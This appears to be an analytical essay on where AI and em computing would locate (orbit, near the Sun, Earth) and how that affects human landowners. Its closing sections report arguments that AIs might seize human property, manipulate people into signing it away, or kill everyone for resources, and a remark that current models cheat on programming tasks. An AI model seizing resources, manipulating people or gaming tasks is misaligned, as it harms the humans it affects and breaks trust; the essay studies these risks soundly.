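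A constellation of a million satellites would need something close to that rate. At 3.7 megawatts per launch, each rocket would carry about 24 satellites of AI1's size. If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, which would take more than 8,000 launches. According to *Starmind* (Canales, 2026), SpaceX has approval or clearance for about 145 Starship launches a year. By the same arithmetic, 145 launches a year could maintain about 17,700 satellites, with a combined power of 2.6 gigawatts.

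Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, and discloses having worked for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence. Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's AI computing before 2030, but finds it credible that much or even most new capacity could go there during the 2030s. It thinks chip production may by then limit growth more than rockets do.

The range around that forecast is very wide. In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship doesn't become rapidly reusable until mid-2030, and SpaceX launches about four gigawatts of computing in 2031. Builders may have added 100 gigawatts on the ground by then. In the fast scenario, Starship starts launching new Starlink satellites in 2026, becomes rapidly reusable by 2027, and has placed up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030. Starship has started launching the new satellites, but rapid reuse is much harder.

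Forethought also assumes that AI does not transform the economy in the meantime, which would be false if the economy doubled every month. Robots might build rockets and launch sites far faster than people can, but they could also build power stations on Earth faster, and a company might not want to wait even a few weeks for a launch. So although the model is a good guide to what today's companies would find profitable, it is poor at predicting how quickly an em economy would move.

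### A few milliseconds from the ground

Moving AI hardware into low orbit would take it off human land but keep it close to human users. At the altitudes in SpaceX's licence, a signal takes between 3.3 and 6.7 milliseconds to travel to a satellite directly overhead and back. A round trip by fibre between New York and Abilene takes about four times as long as the longer of those times. A satellite on the opposite side of Earth could reply through a chain of laser links in about 0.15 seconds, sooner than a computer on the ground there could reply through ordinary fibre.

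Those few milliseconds would feel like several seconds to kilo-ems, so a team of them would not want half its members in orbit. But the whole team could move there together, and Google's formation would fit easily within Hanson's 15 km limit.

SpaceX's constellation would suit fast minds much less well. If a million satellites were spread evenly around the planet, each would have about 640 square kilometres to itself, and neighbouring satellites would be roughly 25 km apart. Most kilo-ems could not talk comfortably even with kilo-ems on the next satellite. This spacing would not hinder copies of an AI model answering separate requests.

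Either kind of constellation would still depend on factories on Earth for chips, panels and rockets, and on crews there to launch replacements every five years or so. Most customers would also be on the ground. If these plans succeed, they will weaken the case that AI computing stays on Earth's surface, but nearly all of it will still be within about 1,000 km of the ground.

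## When energy and cooling would outweigh proximity

Hardware in low orbit would gain sunlight without losing much contact with Earth. A settlement close to the Sun would have far more energy but could not rely on Earth's factories and workers in the same way. In a 2020 essay, Hanson asks when an economy of robots or ems would accept less access to Earth in return for more energy.

### Why Hanson expects a move towards the Sun

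Robots can work in many places that people can't, so Hanson ignores comfort and asks where they would find the most useful resources. But the larger the gains from clustering, the longer he expects the space economy to stay near Earth, even if other sites are much better in other ways.

Hanson argues that a shortage of energy and cooling would eventually outweigh the gains from clustering. Earth has an enormous amount of raw material, which an economy can recycle, but energy ends up as heat and can't be reused, so he thinks it would run short long before materials. He also expects a robot economy to spend a large part of its income on computing, with energy and cooling costing about as much as hardware. Expensive energy would therefore hurt it far more than it hurts the present economy.

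The Sun has most of the solar system's mass and energy. Hanson would put the new cities a little way out from it, where materials stay stable without refrigeration. This would save the cost of moving energy over long distances, and engineers would already have developed heat-tolerant computers for the dense cities on Earth. Most building materials would come from Mercury for a long time, because he thinks moving mass towards the Sun is cheaper than moving energy away from it. Once some firms were there, others would gain by joining them.

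Such a cluster could be compact. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight is a hundred times as strong, so a disc about 1,070 km across would catch as much sunlight as the whole Earth absorbs. A kilo-em at one edge would wait seven subjective seconds for an answer from the other edge, while a kilo-em on Earth would wait more than two subjective minutes for one from the far side of the planet.

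Cooling is harder close to the Sun. A flat black plate that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides reaches about 58°C at Earth's distance and about 770°C at a tenth of it. Computers would have to sit in the shade of their solar collectors and shed all their heat through radiators, with no ocean or river to carry it away. Hanson rejects the common view that computers work more efficiently in the cold. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to absolute temperature, so a computer at twice the absolute temperature would need twice as much. That increase is small where sunlight is a hundred times as strong, as long as the hardware can survive the heat.

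Hanson later conceded that fusion could change his order of events. Some readers had told him that fusion fuel would be easier to get from the giant planets than from the Sun, and might be the cheapest source of energy for a long time. His order would still hold if ships brought the fuel to machines near Earth. But if the whole economy moved to the giant planets to save on transport, the Sun would not be its first home after Earth. He replies that solar technology is now advancing faster than fusion. Fusion fuel also holds so much energy per kilogram that shipping it may cost little compared with its value, which would favour leaving the economy where it is.

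### How large a settlement has to be

A simple illustration shows how the gains from clustering and the price of energy work against each other. Suppose that each halving of a cluster's size divides output per worker by 1.1, which is Hanson's 10% gain per doubling in reverse. An isolated settlement with a thousandth of Earth's economy is almost ten halvings smaller than Earth:

output per worker, compared with Earth = 1 ÷ 1.1<sup>9.97</sup> ≈ 39%

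Suppose also that energy and cooling make up half of all costs on Earth and are free in the settlement. A worker there costs half as much as one on Earth but produces only 39% as much, so the same output costs more in the settlement. The settlement breaks even when its output per worker reaches 50% of Earth's, which happens when it is roughly 1/150 of Earth's size.

The table repeats the calculation for other energy shares. Its last column uses a gain of 3% per doubling, close to what economists find in human cities after correcting for differences between workers.

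| Energy and cooling as a share of costs on Earth | Break-even size with a 10% gain per doubling | Break-even size with a 3% gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% of Earth's economy | 30% of Earth's economy |
| 10% | 46% | 8% |
| 25% | 1/8 | 1/850 |
| 50% | 1/150 | 1/11,000,000 |

If energy's share of costs stayed near today's level, an isolated settlement would need an economy more than two-thirds the size of Earth's before free energy made up for its isolation, and no settlement starts that large. An energy shortage on Earth would lower this threshold by raising the price of energy and so its share of costs. If that share reached half, a settlement with an economy less than a hundredth the size of Earth's could compete.

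Trade lowers the threshold further. Suppose that imports and messages benefit the small settlement as much as having a hundredth of Earth's economy next door. Its effective size rises from 0.1% to 1.1% of Earth's, and its output per worker rises from 39% to 54% of Earth's, which is enough to make the settlement worthwhile. If energy is 5% of costs, even trade as beneficial as having half of Earth's economy next door would not be enough. Trade also favours sites close to Earth, since they can get more sunlight than the ground does and still receive goods and answers quickly.

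A settlement that passes the threshold could grow quickly, because every newcomer makes it more attractive to the next one. If free energy halved its costs, a settlement a tenth of Earth's size would produce about 46% more than Earth for the same spending. If Earth's economy had stopped growing for lack of energy while the settlement doubled every month, the settlement would overtake it in a little over three months. Below the threshold, workers would do better to return to Earth, so somebody would have to cover the early losses or move a large number of workers and factories at once.

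### How many doublings Earth has room for

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that it presents to the Sun, and the planet reflects about 30% of the light, so each square metre absorbs 238 watts on average:

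absorbed sunlight = 1,360 ÷ 4 × 0.7 × 510 trillion m² ≈ 121,000 terawatts

That is about 5,900 times present energy use, or between twelve and thirteen doublings. If energy use grows in step with output, the time left depends on the economy's doubling time.

| Doubling time | Energy use reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Energy use equals all absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 88 years | 188 years |
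| 1 year | 6 years | 12.5 years |
| 4 to 8 months | 2 to 4 years | 4 to 8 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | 12.5 months |

The middle rows come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses American records of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. With present production methods, it would double about once a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and more intensive use of factories, and its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Hanson's economy doubles every month, but even at the slower rates, growth would reach the limit within about a decade.

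Energy use has so far grown more slowly than output. Balbi and Lingam put its average growth since about 1800 at 2% a year, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. At that rate, it would match the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 440 years. AI could shorten that time even without an economic explosion. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers electricity use growing by 15% a year instead of 3%. If all energy use grew that fast, it would match absorbed sunlight in about 62 years.

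Better efficiency would also let the economy grow longer on Earth, but not much longer if it grows fast. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), waste heat rises in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computing. Hanson's reversible computers would be an exception because they would use less energy for each operation. If they cut energy per unit of output a thousandfold, output could double ten more times on Earth. That would take 150 years at today's pace, but ten months in an em economy.

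Ground-based solar power would reach its limit earlier than the table suggests. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar network would supply about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth, which is eight doublings above present energy use. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times what the economy captures now, or between eleven and twelve doublings. With monthly doubling, the two estimates differ by less than four months.

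Binder's figures also complicate Hanson's claim that energy would run short long before materials. A solar network of 1,000 terawatts would need almost 900 million tonnes of copper, about 90% of known reserves. Covering all the land with panels would take more than three times the copper that geologists think miners could eventually extract. Iodine and caesium reserves would run out sooner, at about 100 terawatts, but engineers could extract iodine from seawater and should be able to design panels without caesium. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's model, so the economy could afford much more expensive ores. Hanson is probably right about the whole planet, though shortages of particular metals could slow growth well before energy ran short.

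#### Heat as a limit

Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all release heat that would otherwise stay locked up, and nearly all of it ends up in the surroundings. At present it averages only 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7. After about six doublings, waste heat would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam's formula then gives this warming:

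warming = 288 K × (1.01<sup>1/4</sup> − 1) ≈ 0.7°C

The formula leaves out changes in clouds and water vapour. Balbi and Lingam applied it to forecasts for the United States and western Europe and got 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The real warming could therefore be noticeably larger than the formula predicts.

By the same formula, waste heat would warm Earth by about 6°C after nine doublings, which Balbi and Lingam consider enough to risk a global collapse of biodiversity. After about twelve doublings, Earth would be 42°C hotter and could begin to lose its oceans to space. If the economy doubled every month, the second stage would come three months after the first.

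Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway. Panels that absorbed all the sunlight reaching them and turned it all into electricity would add only the 30% that the planet now reflects, which would delay each stage by less than two doublings. Real panels turn only part of the light into electricity, so their advantage is smaller.

Machines could tolerate a hotter planet than people can, but cooling would soon limit them too. If fusion reactors released as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, the formula gives an average surface temperature of about 69°C. Doubling that heat output would raise the temperature to 106°C, too hot for Hanson's water-cooled cities. Fusion on Earth would therefore allow only one or two doublings beyond the sunlight limit. Governments might stop the growth much earlier to protect human residents. Capping global waste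 heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight would give builders a reason to leave Earth six or seven doublings sooner.

#### Room beside Earth

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing. It can overheat its planet and die out, stop growing, or move its power plants and heavy industry into space. They also mention ways to block some sunlight, which would offset the heat but leave less energy to collect.

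AI economies could expand into space while staying near Earth. A disc as wide as the Moon's orbit would intercept about 5,200 times as much sunlight as Earth absorbs. In principle, that leaves room for twelve more doublings within the Moon's orbit. Builders would have to avoid blocking Earth's sunlight, find stable orbits and get materials from the Moon or asteroids, so they could probably use only part of that sunlight. The computers would have to be in space with the panels, because beaming the power down would heat Earth.

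Kilo-ems on opposite sides of that disc would wait about 85 subjective minutes for an answer, so most close colleagues would still have to be near each other. But the economy could stay around Earth even after most of it had moved into space. Twelve more doublings would take about 180 years at today's pace and one year in Hanson's em economy. The full output of the Sun is much larger. Forethought estimates that solar power in space could supply a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth, enough for about thirty doublings.

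Cheap energy could also draw an economy away before Earth was full, if it let a settlement grow faster. In Binder's model, an automated economy running largely on fossil fuels could double about every seven months. Free energy would shorten that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. An economy running on today's solar panels would need about 17 months, since its power plants take more than a year and a half to produce enough to replace themselves. A settlement with free energy could grow three times as fast as the solar-powered economy. If it started at 1/150 the size of Earth's economy, it would catch up in about five years, even if Earth still had plenty of room.

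That calculation leaves out the settlement's losses from being small and assumes that Earth keeps using today's panels. Binder calculates that much lighter panels, built to last only a year, could generate as much energy in about ten days as was used to make them. If factories on Earth could build such panels, energy would no longer limit growth there, and a settlement would gain little speed from having more of it. The settlement would then attract most activity only when Earth began to run out of room or approach its heat limit.

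### Taking the supply chain along

The break-even formula assumes that a small settlement can make everything Earth makes, only less efficiently, but a real settlement might be unable to make some things at all. In *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that a self-sufficient colony would have to reproduce an entire industrial economy at a small scale. Existing factories depend on Earth's gravity, mild temperatures, air, cheap water, and surroundings large enough to absorb their waste heat. Engineers would have to redesign almost everything, and colonies in different parts of the solar system would need different designs.

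Small markets make such redesigns very expensive. If a new machine costs $10 billion to develop and sells ten million units on Earth, development adds $1,000 to the cost of each. In a market a thousandth of that size, it sells ten thousand units, and development adds $1 million to each. The colony could enlarge its market by exporting, but only if its goods were cheap enough to make to offset the cost of shipping them to Earth. Shalizi expects the colony to sell at most raw materials or scientific knowledge, and to depend on Earth for nearly everything else. If it tried to replace its imports, it might have room for only one producer in each industry, with little competition and slow innovation.

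Economists often point out that a place that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade by specialising in what it does least badly. Shalizi answers that this explains how to employ workers and machines already in space, but not why anyone would send them there.

Hanson made a similar argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), two decades before his essay on the Sun. He thought futurists underestimate how much wealth depends on a worldwide division of labour. European farmers could settle in America because their communities were largely self-sufficient and their methods worked there. A space colony could exchange plenty of data with Earth but import only a tiny part of the materials and equipment it used. Hanson noted that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica or under the sea, yet few people were interested in either.

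An economy of ems would avoid some of these problems, because its workers would need no air or food and engineers on Earth could send designs and copies of skilled workers by radio. Shalizi also assumes that the market in space stays small for a long time. If that market doubled every month, a settlement could grow from a thousandth the size of Earth's present economy to equal it in ten months, and investors might accept high development costs in return for later sales. They would still need equipment that could grow that fast away from Earth.

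#### Factories that copy themselves

A factory that could build copies of itself from local materials would need few supplies from home. Engineers call the share it can make locally its closure. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modelled how robots might reach full closure on the Moon. Their scenario starts with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years. The first machines would build cruder ones, roughly at the level of 1700s technology, and each later generation would be more advanced. Earth would supply complete electronic units at first, then only chips, until the lunar industry could build its own chip-making machines.

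In the basic case, the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes from Earth, it could have 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues describe their model as very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth. The plan also requires robots that can build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

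Chips are the hardest part to make locally because they require heavy, complicated equipment. Importing them makes the first factory much simpler, but the imports needed grow with the number of factories. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes an earlier design for a 100-tonne factory with 80% closure, so each copy would need 20 tonnes from Earth. After ten doublings there would be about a thousand factories, and doubling their number again would take 20,000 tonnes of imports. Raising closure to 99% would delay imports on that scale by only a little over four doublings. An economy that doubled every month would soon have to make everything itself or grow only as fast as deliveries allowed.

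*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that adding asteroid material to lunar resources would allow full physical closure, and that designers should favour simple machines made from common minerals. Such machines would probably be slower and less efficient than the best ones on Earth, so the settlement would gain independence but produce less.

An industry that serves Earth may not need to be independent of it at first. According to *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023), lunar companies could cut costs much as companies on Earth do, because their equipment would initially come from Earth's factories and benefit from improvements there. This reasonably answers the worry about small markets, but it depends on the lunar industry staying tied to Earth.

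Self-replicating factories would help Earth's economy too. They could copy themselves in a desert, where air would carry away their heat, suppliers would be nearby and no rockets would be needed. They would reduce the minimum size of a viable settlement, which makes early departures more likely. But they alone wouldn't make a distant site more productive than one on Earth, so they would move most activity away only if Earth also faced a shortage.

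### Leaving before it pays

Some groups might leave Earth even if most firms preferred to stay. Tim Freeman, a reader replying to Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, accepted that signal delay could keep each organised community of fast minds small, but argued that growth doesn't require organisation. If each community founds more than one offshoot, and the offshoots do the same, he reasoned, they will eventually fill the universe with computers, though perhaps as "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

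Freeman's argument is consistent with clustering, since every community in it could be compact. It shows that clustering can't keep all fast minds near Earth forever, provided that some offshoots can support themselves. Where most activity happens in the meantime depends on relative growth rates. A settlement with an economy a millionth the size of Earth's is twenty doublings behind. If it doubles every year while Earth's doubles every fifteen, it catches up in a little over 21 years. If both double every month, the settlement's economy remains a millionth the size of Earth's until Earth's growth slows.

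Hanson has himself modelled this kind of expansion between the stars. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, argues that selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever most people want. Hanson (2008) models a wave of colonists limited only by nature and their rivals, and assumes that technology has nearly stopped improving after a million years of development and is available to almost everyone. Colonists in that world lose little by being far from centres of innovation, whereas colonists from a young, fast-changing em economy would lose much more. The two parts of Hanson's work need not conflict, because they describe different periods.

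Settlers may also have motives other than profit. In *Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the long-term future, tentatively argues that distant resources are a poor reason to settle far from Earth. Mining is a small part of the world economy, and people prefer a nearby supply that meets their needs to a vast one far away. Space near Earth is good enough for most other profitable activities, such as collecting solar power. Armstrong expects people to go further out for exploration, military aims, tourism, prestige or escape, which would make the pattern of settlement harder to predict.

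One commenter on Armstrong's post compared this with Polynesian voyages, in which exploratory vessels cost a few percent of the local economy and settlers may have gone less for new resources than to have more of an island to themselves. Another commenter thought early colonists wouldn't matter much, because later ones with better economic reasons would easily overtake them. But settlers who went for prestige or escape could make profitable settlement possible sooner by paying the fixed costs that worry Shalizi, such as the first rockets, mines and redesigned machines.

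Rivalry between states or companies could have a larger effect. By Forethought's figures, a thousandth of the solar energy available in space would be a million times what Earth's surface could supply. A state or company that fears losing this energy to a rival might start collecting it well before the project could earn a normal profit. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists how to allocate newly valuable resources beyond Earth among the problems that new laws and institutions would have to handle quickly.

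Starting too early would also be dangerous for whoever did it. In Binder's model, an automated economy doubles every year if it reinvests all its output and every 20 months if it reinvests half. After five years, the first would be 32 times its original size and the second eight times. A state that spent half its output on a space project with no early return would then have a quarter of its rival's industry on Earth, and could struggle to defend either its territory or its solar collectors. The project would sacrifice less growth as Earth fills up, because factories there would have less room to expand. Rivals therefore have the most reason to start in the last few doublings before Earth's limit. If one succeeds, most energy use could leave Earth sooner than a comparison of ordinary costs would suggest.

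## What clustering means for land held by humans

While most activity remains on or near Earth, ems have to share the planet with the people who already own it. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says ems would crowd into a few cities and leave the rest of the planet to humans, "at least for a while". All humans would have to retire, but as a group they would be rich and get richer fast, because their investments would grow with the em economy.

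"At least for a while" could mean a short time. In the same interview, Hanson says that the em era may last only a year or two and that he doesn't know what would come next. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, quotes his prediction that later economies "could fill the Earth within a few objective decades". A farmer could therefore keep a farm through the em era and still lose it within thirty years.

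The clustering argument also implies, less comfortingly, that if fast minds have strong reasons to stay near Earth, nearly everything they use has to come from Earth. Resources elsewhere in the solar system don't relieve the pressure on Earth's resources until someone goes to get them. Humans already behave this way, digging mines in Australia even though the asteroids hold far more metal.

### A small city with a large supply area

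A kilo-em at the centre of a city with a 15 km radius could talk comfortably with everyone in it. The city would cover about 700 square kilometres, or 0.0005% of Earth's land. Even a dozen such cities would displace few people.

Their energy supply could need much more space. Suppose the cities and the factories that serve them use 100 terawatts, five times as much as humanity uses now. At 6,000 terawatts for all the land on Earth, Binder's solar network would average 40 watts per square metre:

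area = 100 trillion watts ÷ 40 watts per m² = 2.5 million km²

That is 1.7% of Earth's land, slightly more than the area of Algeria and about 3,500 times the area of the city. If the panels were further apart and averaged only 10 watts per square metre, they would take up as much land as Canada.

Growth would soon outdate these figures. The network would cover all the land on Earth after six more doublings, which would take ninety years at today's rate of economic growth but six months in Hanson's em economy. His "few objective decades" therefore implies that growth slows down, that ems become far more efficient, or that most of their energy comes from sources that need little land.

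Several sources could meet that last condition. At sea, the same panels would cover 0.7% of the ocean and displace no farms, though they would shade fishing grounds and need ports and cables on the coast. Nuclear plants are more compact. If each gigawatt took up three square kilometres, 100 terawatts would need 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Italy. But today's reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so the plants would release another 200 terawatts of heat. Putting both the panels and the computers in orbit would remove most of the demand for energy and cooling on the ground, leaving mainly mines, factories and launch sites.

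Cooling would affect coasts even if the power came from elsewhere. Carrying away 100 terawatts with Hanson's mixture of ice and water would take about 170,000 tonnes of coolant per second, roughly four-fifths of the average flow of the Amazon. According to Reason, Hanson expects em cities to be by the sea and closer to the poles, and suggests the first might be in Norway. If all this heat went into the North Sea and none escaped, the water would warm by a little over 1°C a month. In practice, currents and the air would spread the heat. Because 100 terawatts is less than 0.1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, fishing communities near the outlets would notice the warming long before it had a noticeable effect on global temperature.

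### Which owners would gain

The effect on landowners would depend on where their land is and what it can supply.

| Land | What ems would want from it | Who could gain | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In or beside an em city | Building sites, cooling water, ports | Owners who sell or lease | Tenants, neighbours, owners who want to stay |
| Suited to energy or mining | Solar farms, reactors, metals | Owners of the surface or the minerals | Tenant farmers, people who buy food, users of the same water |
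| Remote, with few resources | Little at first | Owners who wait for later buyers | Communities without secure legal ownership, if growth continues |

Land inside the cities would probably rise in value the most, but so little of it would be needed that few people would benefit. Owners who refused to sell would find it hard to keep living there because of the heat and chemicals. A single refusal could also block a cooling pipe that serves thousands of buildings, so builders would press governments to force a sale. Land beside a cluster would be dangerous too, because the cluster would be an obvious target in a war. In the summary of his book, Hanson suggests that big em cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones.

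Demand for energy could affect far more landowners. At 40 watts per square metre, a hectare of solar panels would produce about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. If ems paid one cent per kilowatt-hour to use the site, the owner would receive $35,000 a year, far more than ordinary farmland earns in rent. If em hardware used no more power than a human brain, about 20 watts, the same hectare could run 20,000 ems at human speed, whereas a hectare of crops feeds only a few people.

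A farmer who owned the land could become rich, while one who rented it would probably have to leave. Food would become more expensive as solar farms replaced fields, unless cheap em labour made it possible to produce food on much less land. People with neither land nor investments would be most at risk. Hanson told MIT IDE that everyone should have assets or insurance to cover their needs in such a future. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* reports that he recommends stocks, real estate and intellectual property.

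Owning shares wouldn't guarantee that someone could still afford land. Suppose the economy and an investor's shares both double in value every month, but the investor spends half of each month's gain. After two years, the investor would be nearly 17,000 times richer, but their share of the economy would be a thousandth of what it was. They could easily afford manufactured goods, but perhaps not a site that ems also wanted, because its price could rise with the whole economy.

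People who already owned land would avoid that bidding, but they might still have to pay tax on its value. If a farm's price rose a thousandfold, an annual tax of 1% would be ten times the farm's original price. The owner could borrow against the land or lease part of it, but might be unable to keep all of it as a farm. Governments could prevent this by taxing the land according to its present use.

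#### Owners who never sell

Heat, dust and polluted water can spread onto land that humans haven't sold. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks this kind of damage is a more plausible danger to humans than machines blocking out the Sun. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. Owners of remote land might escape the first mines and solar farms, but a change in the climate would still affect them.

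Courts can order polluters to stop or pay for the damage, but human courts would be far too slow. An economy that doubled every month would become almost 17 million times larger during a two-year case. Humans could hire em lawyers, and em judges could decide cases in hours of clock time. Even then, someone would have to measure the damage and enforce the ruling against the most powerful firms in the world. Limits agreed before growth began would probably protect neighbours better than lawsuits afterwards.

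### Whether ems would respect human ownership

The value of land and the security of its ownership are separate matters. A desert could be worth a fortune to its owner if ems respected property, but its value would give ems who didn't a reason to seize it. Land that nobody wanted might be safe even without a working court.

Hanson's main argument that human property would be secure is that ems would depend on property too. In a passage that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson compares humans to retirees. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. Ems might leave humans and their savings alone for the same reasons if they shared those systems with humans and knew many humans. Retired ems would also live on savings and run slowly,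 so they would have similar vulnerabilities. In *Book Review*, Alexander compares retired ems to today's organised pensioners and suggests they might use their political influence to protect slow, rich people in general.

Caplan replies that ems would have far more time in which to change their minds. If each em generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculates, the chance in one human year would be about 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations a year. A kilo-em experiences 1,000 years in that time, so with generations of 25 years there would be only 40:

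chance of seizure in one year = 1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup> ≈ 18%

Over a two-year em era, the chance would be about 33%. The 0.5% is Caplan's illustration, and nobody has evidence for the true number. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation, but long-established property laws might become harder to overturn. Still, Caplan is right that protection lasting a few human years would have to survive an enormous amount of em politics.

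Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he offered "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry. Caplan replies in a 2016 Econlib follow-up that this doesn't answer the calculation. In a shorter Econlib assessment, he adds that the risk would probably rise, because ems would soon develop a separate identity and social life while humans held most of the wealth and did no work. He expects firms to choose docile ems, and thinks these would leave humans in charge.

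#### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar case for AI systems that aren't copies of people. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska. They could do it by winning a war or changing the constitution, but each state would then fear being next. Assadi would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own property, so that they too would lose if property rights became insecure.

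The host, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could draw a clear line between those who do useful work and those who don't, so taking land from idle humans need not frighten a productive AI. Assadi replies that today's productive AI may be obsolete tomorrow, and would then be in the humans' position. His reply depends on AIs expecting newer models to replace them. An old AI would have less to fear if its owners could keep upgrading it, though Assadi asks why humans couldn't be upgraded too.

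Assadi also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the Bolsheviks also disrupted the work of the people who ran the farms and factories, and retired humans wouldn't be running any. Land reform in Japan after the Second World War is a closer comparison. The government forced landlords to sell farmland cheaply to their tenants, and the economy went on to grow quickly. So a society can evidently take land from one idle group without destroying everyone's confidence in property.

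Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely more on trade. They argue that if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, humans and AIs would make many small exchanges that benefit both. The value of future exchanges would give each side a reason to keep the peace. Assadi says their proposal expects AIs to want human labour, which ems would not need. Humans could still offer land. A lease would suit this argument better than a sale, because the owner would keep something to trade. But it would protect the owner only while the tenant was better off paying rent than taking the land.

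Others doubt that human ownership would survive at all. In *On owning galaxies*, Lermen (2026) argues that property always depends on force, and that the Aztecs' wealth didn't protect them from the Spanish. Many AIs might agree to respect each other's property, but the agreement would not include humans. Lermen adds that a much more intelligent AI could probably persuade people to legally sign away everything they own. Rules against selling the last of one's land might help against this, but they would have no effect on an AI that ignored the law.

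Alexander replied to Lermen that AI might keep obeying published rules of behaviour, including an instruction to follow the law. Present governments and forms of wealth could then survive into the new economy, because powerful people would want to keep them and nobody would have time to replace them. Another commenter answered that current models still cheat on programming tasks, so they have not fully learned to follow their rules. Whether human ownership lasts may therefore depend more on how engineers train the first powerful AIs than on how valuable the land is.

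### Why plentiful resources in space might not protect Earth

Some optimists argue that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so much more to offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. He compares asking an AI that was collecting all of that light to leave a gap for Earth with asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to hand over the money, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it.

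Yudkowsky also argues that gains from trade wouldn't be enough to keep humans safe, even though a place that is worse at making everything can still benefit from trading. In his example, two countries making hot dogs and buns reduce their total work from 76 hours to 70 by trading. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep what they have. It doesn't show that the stronger country would gain more from the weaker one's labour than from taking its land. Yudkowsky notes that European settlers could have traded with Native Americans but often gained more by taking their land.

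The argument assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies make more money from AIs that pursue their goals persistently, so they would keep building such AIs even if some others were content with little. He is also describing an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He accepts that an AI that did care could keep everyone alive on about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts per person.

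Clustering further weakens the optimists' argument, which assumes that the AI will find it easy to use distant resources instead of Earth's. An economy that works much less well when spread out would use Earth's resources first. Soares adds that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between the Sun and Earth's living things, because it could take energy from both.

#### Reasons an AI might hold back

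In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, several readers pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault chooses causes he likes, and that an AI would have many other uses for the resources. An AI's generosity would save Earth only if some of it went to humans.

Another reader thought it mattered that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a request for something new. In a separate exchange, someone compared Earth to a national park, because Earth's share of the solar system's planetary mass is probably no larger than the parks' share of Earth's land. A critic answered that the comparison fails if land is weighted by its economic productivity. Clustering supports the critic at first, because Earth is the most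 valuable site while the AI economy is centred there. Protecting it then would be more like preserving a meadow in the middle of Manhattan. The park comparison would become more convincing if most activity moved close to the Sun.

Taking land by force also has drawbacks. One commenter argued that humans would fight back, that other AIs might stop trusting the attacker, and that the materials gained would be easy to get elsewhere. Others thought a sufficiently advanced AI could build weapons that killed everyone before any resistance began. The point about trust is much like Assadi's argument. Losing trust would matter most where many AIs of similar strength had to deal with one another.

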